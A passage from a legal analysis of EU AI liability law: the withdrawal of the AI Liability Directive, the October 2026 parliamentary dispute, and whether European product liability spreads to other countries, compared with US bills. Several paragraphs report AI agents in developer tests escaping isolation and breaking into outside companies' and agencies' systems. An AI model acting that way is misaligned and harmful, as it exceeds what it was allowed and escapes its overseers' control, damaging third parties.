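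Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had meanwhile asked the European Parliament's research service for an additional impact study, which was published on 19 September 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the proposal's history, the study recommended covering general-purpose AI (models that can perform many tasks) and software more generally. It also discussed mixing fault-based and strict liability, and favoured a directly applicable regulation over a directive. These changes would have made the proposal achieve more, and Wagner had considered it too complicated for what it achieved.

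Members of Parliament were divided. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal, had also led the work on Parliament's 2020 resolution. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss wanted to combine 27 national liability laws, but said that lawmakers should consider dropping the text if it brought no added value.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to make a new proposal or take another approach. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, predicted more legal fragmentation and accused the Commission of surrendering.

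Lagodinsky did not have a majority in the Internal Market Committee, which rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 on 20 May, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. In its opinion, the committee also urged the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejection. The Commission completed the withdrawal with a notice in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, as Digital Policy Alert reported in *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

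Some critics suspected that the United States was behind the decision. The February announcement followed a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation. Frattone thinks American opposition may have had some influence, but notes that the proposal already had poor prospects. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* mentions pressure from the technology industry for simpler rules. The timing alone is weak evidence of American influence, especially since member states had shown little enthusiasm for the proposal.

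The Internal Market Committee's reasons come closest to Wagner's, since he too had asked whether a second directive was necessary at this stage of the technology's development. The Commission never adopted that view. In October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents the national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Governments may have shared Wagner's doubts, but they may also have wanted to protect their own tort law or their AI industries. Wagner was right to doubt that the proposal would pass, but its withdrawal doesn't show that it failed because it was redundant.

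### The dispute of October 2026

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing entered the systems of outside companies, which revived the debate about liability. In Parliament on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called on the Commission to bring the directive back, according to the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the manufacturer of an exploding phone charger, which everyone expects to pay for the damage. She wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development, and told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

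Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. She argued that Europe is falling behind American and Chinese developers and must lead in developing AI to shape the world's rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had also called the AI Act sufficient at a summit in Dublin the week before. Síkela said more cautiously that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive cover certain aspects of liability. The division did not entirely follow party lines, since Voss called for an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

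Kokalari and Virkkunen's argument is reasonable if the aim is to prevent accidents. But Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that a fine under the Act does not compensate the victim. The phone charger is also a poor comparison for the test incidents. Under the 2024 Directive, the manufacturer of defective AI software is liable to an injured consumer on the same basis as a charger manufacturer. But in the test incidents, the victims were businesses, and the developer had not necessarily released the model.

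The harm to businesses falls within the gaps Wagner identified. If an agent enters a company's network, the company may lose business data or revenue, or have to pay experts to investigate. The Product Liability Directive covers none of this. Wagner did not discuss the other problem, because the gaps he identified concern types of harm and he assumed the manufacturer had put the product on the market.

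Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. This makes sense if a thief steals an unfinished machine from a factory, but is less convincing if a developer gives an AI agent hacking tools and fails to isolate it from the internet. Gori asks whether it is enough that the developer did not want the agent to escape, or whether the developer's precautions should count.

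The AI Liability Directive would have avoided this problem, because it covered fault-based claims for any damage an AI system caused and did not require a prior sale. But reviving the 2022 text would probably do little for these victims. Its disclosure orders applied only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model in a test would probably not have been one. Its presumption of causation would have applied only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove, which is unlikely if the developer simply left an internet connection open. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing, or the 2024 study's proposal to include general-purpose AI, would come closer to solving the problem.

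For now, fault-based claims depend on national tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. The applicable law is normally that of the country where the damage occurs. A French company can in principle recover financial losses caused by someone else's negligence. A German company generally needs damage to its property or another protected right, or the breach of a protective norm. So it can claim more easily if the agent wiped its servers than if the agent only read some files and the company had to pay for an investigation.

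Wagner's theory of protective norms may help that German company. The Commission maintains that providers of the most advanced models must reduce the risk of losing control of them from the start of their main training run, long before release. If a court decides that this duty is meant to protect individual companies, a breach could support a claim for the cost of the investigation. The court could instead decide that the duty protects only the public at large, since the AI Act describes the risks as "systemic". Even if the company wins this point, it still has to prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence will be in the developer's records of the test.

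## Has European product liability become a world model?

Wagner's 2022 article has "Brussels Effect" in its subtitle, but he discussed the subject only in half a page at the end. He wrote that the proposed Product Liability Directive had what it takes to become a "global pioneer and lighthouse" in adapting product liability law to digital products. He based this on the merits of the draft. He did not say which countries would follow the EU, by when, or how to tell whether they had. He made no such forecast for the AI Liability Directive.

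### Two ways for a European rule to spread

The term "Brussels Effect" comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who set out the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and expanded it into a book in 2020. In her theory, EU rules spread in two ways. Companies that must follow them in Europe may find it cheaper, or better for their reputation, to follow them everywhere. Lawmakers in other countries also pass similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply ask them to. Wagner does not separate the two, but his image of a lighthouse fits imitation by lawmakers better.

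Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five conditions for the company route. Product liability meets only some of them.

| Condition | Does product liability meet it? |
|---|---|
| A large consumer market | Yes. Few global manufacturers can afford to leave the EU. |
| The capacity to make and enforce rules | Partly. The EU writes the rules, but enforcement depends on victims who sue. |
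| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Partly. The EU is ahead on software, but American courts award far more money. |
| A target that cannot move away | Yes. A factory can move, but the consumers stay in Europe. |
| Production that is hard to divide by market | It depends. A company can pay damages in one country only, but it may sell one design everywhere. |

The strictness condition is harder for European product liability to meet than it seems. Bradford herself observes that the EU relies less than the United States on lawsuits to keep unsafe products off the market, and more on regulation in advance. A company that sells in both markets must already take American juries into account. The 2024 Directive gives it a new reason to change a product mainly where EU law goes further, for instance on missing security updates.

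The last condition matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. A manufacturer sells 100,000 lawnmowers a year in the EU and another 100,000 in a country where victims rarely sue. A device that stops the blade costs €5 per mower and reduces the damages the manufacturer expects to pay by €8 per mower in the EU and €2 in the other country. The manufacturer will fit the device to its EU mowers. Fitting it to the others would cost €500,000 a year and save only €200,000, so it will do this only if making two versions would add more than €300,000 a year to its costs.

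Software has different costs. Once the company has written a security patch for its European mowers, it can send the same patch to all the others for almost nothing. But it can also switch a feature on or off by country far more cheaply than a factory can vary a blade.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in August, a month before the Commission's proposals. They expected parts of the AI Act to spread by both routes. On liability, they thought companies would be more likely to extend a change worldwide if it came early in development, such as training a large model differently, or if its cost was mostly fixed, such as monitoring a system after release. A change to the interface is easier to limit to Europe.

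They still decline to predict how companies would respond to liability rules. A developer far removed from the people who use its model may simply buy insurance, raise its prices or shift the risk to customers by contract. Its product would then stay the same even in Europe, so there would be no change to spread elsewhere. They cite a 2021 review of research that found only limited and inconclusive evidence that liability makes companies more careful. They also cite a study for the Commission that found at least 798 court claims under the 1985 Directive between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year across the EU. The study probably missed some cases, and many disputes end in a settlement.

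### What websites did with European privacy law

The best data on the company route come from data protection. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, Google and Facebook revised their privacy policies for users everywhere, and many observers took this as proof of the Brussels Effect. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late 2017 to October 2019 and compared a hand-coded sample with nine requirements of the regulation.

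Of the 150 American websites in the sample, 52 met more than half of the requirements for European users by October 2018, but only 10 did so for American users. Distinguishing between the two groups takes little effort. In April 2018, a sentence in Airbnb's policy let any user ask the company to erase personal data. In January 2019, Airbnb changed the sentence so that it applied "in certain jurisdictions".

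Frankenreiter also examined why some companies treated everyone alike. Large websites were more likely than small ones to have one policy for all users, and the share of European visitors made no clear difference. If companies were avoiding the cost of running two systems, small websites and those with many European visitors should have been the most likely to have a single policy. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to have one, presumably because their users care about discretion. This part of the analysis covers only 70 websites, but it does not suggest that cost was the main reason.

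Wagner cites Frankenreiter's article in the footnote to his forecast but does not discuss its result, which weakens part of the case that companies will extend European rules to other markets. A company can easily limit a right to compensation to Europeans, just as it can limit a right to have data erased. A safer blade or a better-trained model is more like a change to a website's structure, which Frankenreiter thinks is harder to confine to one market and which his method could not measure. His data therefore suggest that Americans will not get European rights, but provide little evidence about whether they will get safer products.

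### How the 1985 Directive spread

Imitation by lawmakers has been more common. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, more than a dozen countries outside the EU modelled their law on the 1985 Directive. Australia did so in 1992, and China, Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea followed by 2000. Russia, Israel and Quebec also used it as a model. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, whose main trading partner is the EU, adopted it early.

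Wagner notes that the 1985 Directive mostly followed US law, so these countries were choosing the European version of a largely American idea. Mathias Reimann, a specialist in comparative law on whom Siegmann and Anderljung rely, gives two reasons for the choice. Americans sued far more often and won far more money than people anywhere else, and other governments did not want to take on that expense. The Directive was also short, clear and available in many languages, while American law differs from state to state.

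The 2024 Directive is less attractive as a model than the old one because it is tougher on manufacturers and much longer. Wagner admits that the 2022 draft lost some of the style and beauty of the original, but he thinks readers will accept this because a union of 27 countries needs more detail. That is a good defence within Europe, but it will not persuade a legislator in Seoul, who has only one legal system to think about.

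The countries that copied the 1985 Directive have a reason to look at its successor, because they inherited some of its problems. Japan's statute, for example, defined a product as a movable, which raised the same doubts about software as in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expect such countries to find the new European rules easiest to adopt. They tentatively conclude that imitation is likely, but add that it is hard to prove that EU law caused a similar law elsewhere.

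Even when other countries copy European product liability law, little may change for victims or manufacturers. Reimann called the spread of the 1985 Directive a "hollow victory", and Siegmann and Anderljung found little evidence that people in the countries that copied it sued under the new statutes.

Asia-Pacific countries took between 7 and 15 years to copy the 1985 Directive. At that pace, the first copies of the 2024 Directive would appear there between 2031 and 2039. The new rules do not yet apply even in the EU, so it is far too early to count a lack of imitators against Wagner.

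### Reforms since 2022

The United Kingdom is an obvious candidate. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the 1985 Directive and stayed in force after Brexit. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing whether the Act suits digital products and AI. The Commission can hardly ignore the European revision, but it is free to recommend a different approach.

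Brazil shows how difficult it is to trace the EU's influence. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill under which judges would reverse the burden of proof if the workings of an AI system made proof excessively burdensome for the victim. This looks very similar to the EU's presumption for complex cases. But Brazil's consumer code has allowed judges to reverse the burden of proof in favour of consumers since 1990, so the drafters may not have needed an EU model.

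In the United States, the idea that AI is a product has grown mostly out of domestic law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The claims could concern defects in the app but not the ideas it expressed. The judge drew this line without relying on European courts, which will have to draw a similar one between software and information after the *Krone* judgment.

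A few months later Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue under federal law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI with a defective toy car whose manufacturer has to pay when it injures a child. A committee summary lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among the grounds for a claim. These are standard categories of American product liability, which suggests that the senators adapted their own law rather than the EU's. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a provision that makes developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, and warns that the bill would set American AI back.

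Hawley returned to the subject after AI agents broke into the systems of government agencies and outside companies. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he called AI agents "a product" and said that those who make them recklessly should pay if the agents crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). By the next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on such hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

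This plan has little in common with the 2024 Directive apart from the word "product". Hawley wants developers to pay for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and he wants criminal penalties for hacking to apply to both. Under the Directive, a claimant does not have to prove fault, but a bank that loses business during an attack cannot claim. The American plan requires claimants to prove more but allows more of them to sue. Wagner would not object to its liability for users, because it is based on fault.

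Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that the common law (law that judges develop case by case) is flexible enough to deal with AI. But he still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, which would go further than the EU has. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

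### Resistance in Washington

None of this has much momentum in Congress. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee preferred to talk about competition with China, and President Trump has relied on a voluntary safety commitment by AI companies that he calls "morally binding". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

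Congress could even reduce liability. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, co-written by Trahan, that would block state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so if Congress does not exempt ordinary damages claims, Americans could lose some of their existing protection while Europeans gain more.

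American pressure may also discourage other countries from following the EU. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. In *Grundstrukturen des Kollisionsrechts der Digitalisierung*, a study of the international reach of EU digital laws such as the AI Act, Segger-Piening (2026) warns that the hoped-for Brussels Effect may have the opposite impact.

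Product liability is less exposed to this danger than the laws Segger-Piening examines. It applies to a local bicycle factory as much as to a Californian software company, and it makes companies pay damages to injured people rather than fines to a government. A country that adopts the European rules can also point out that American senators want to treat AI as a product. That may help the rules spread, but it will be harder to tell whether a new law came from Brussels, Washington or the country's own courts.
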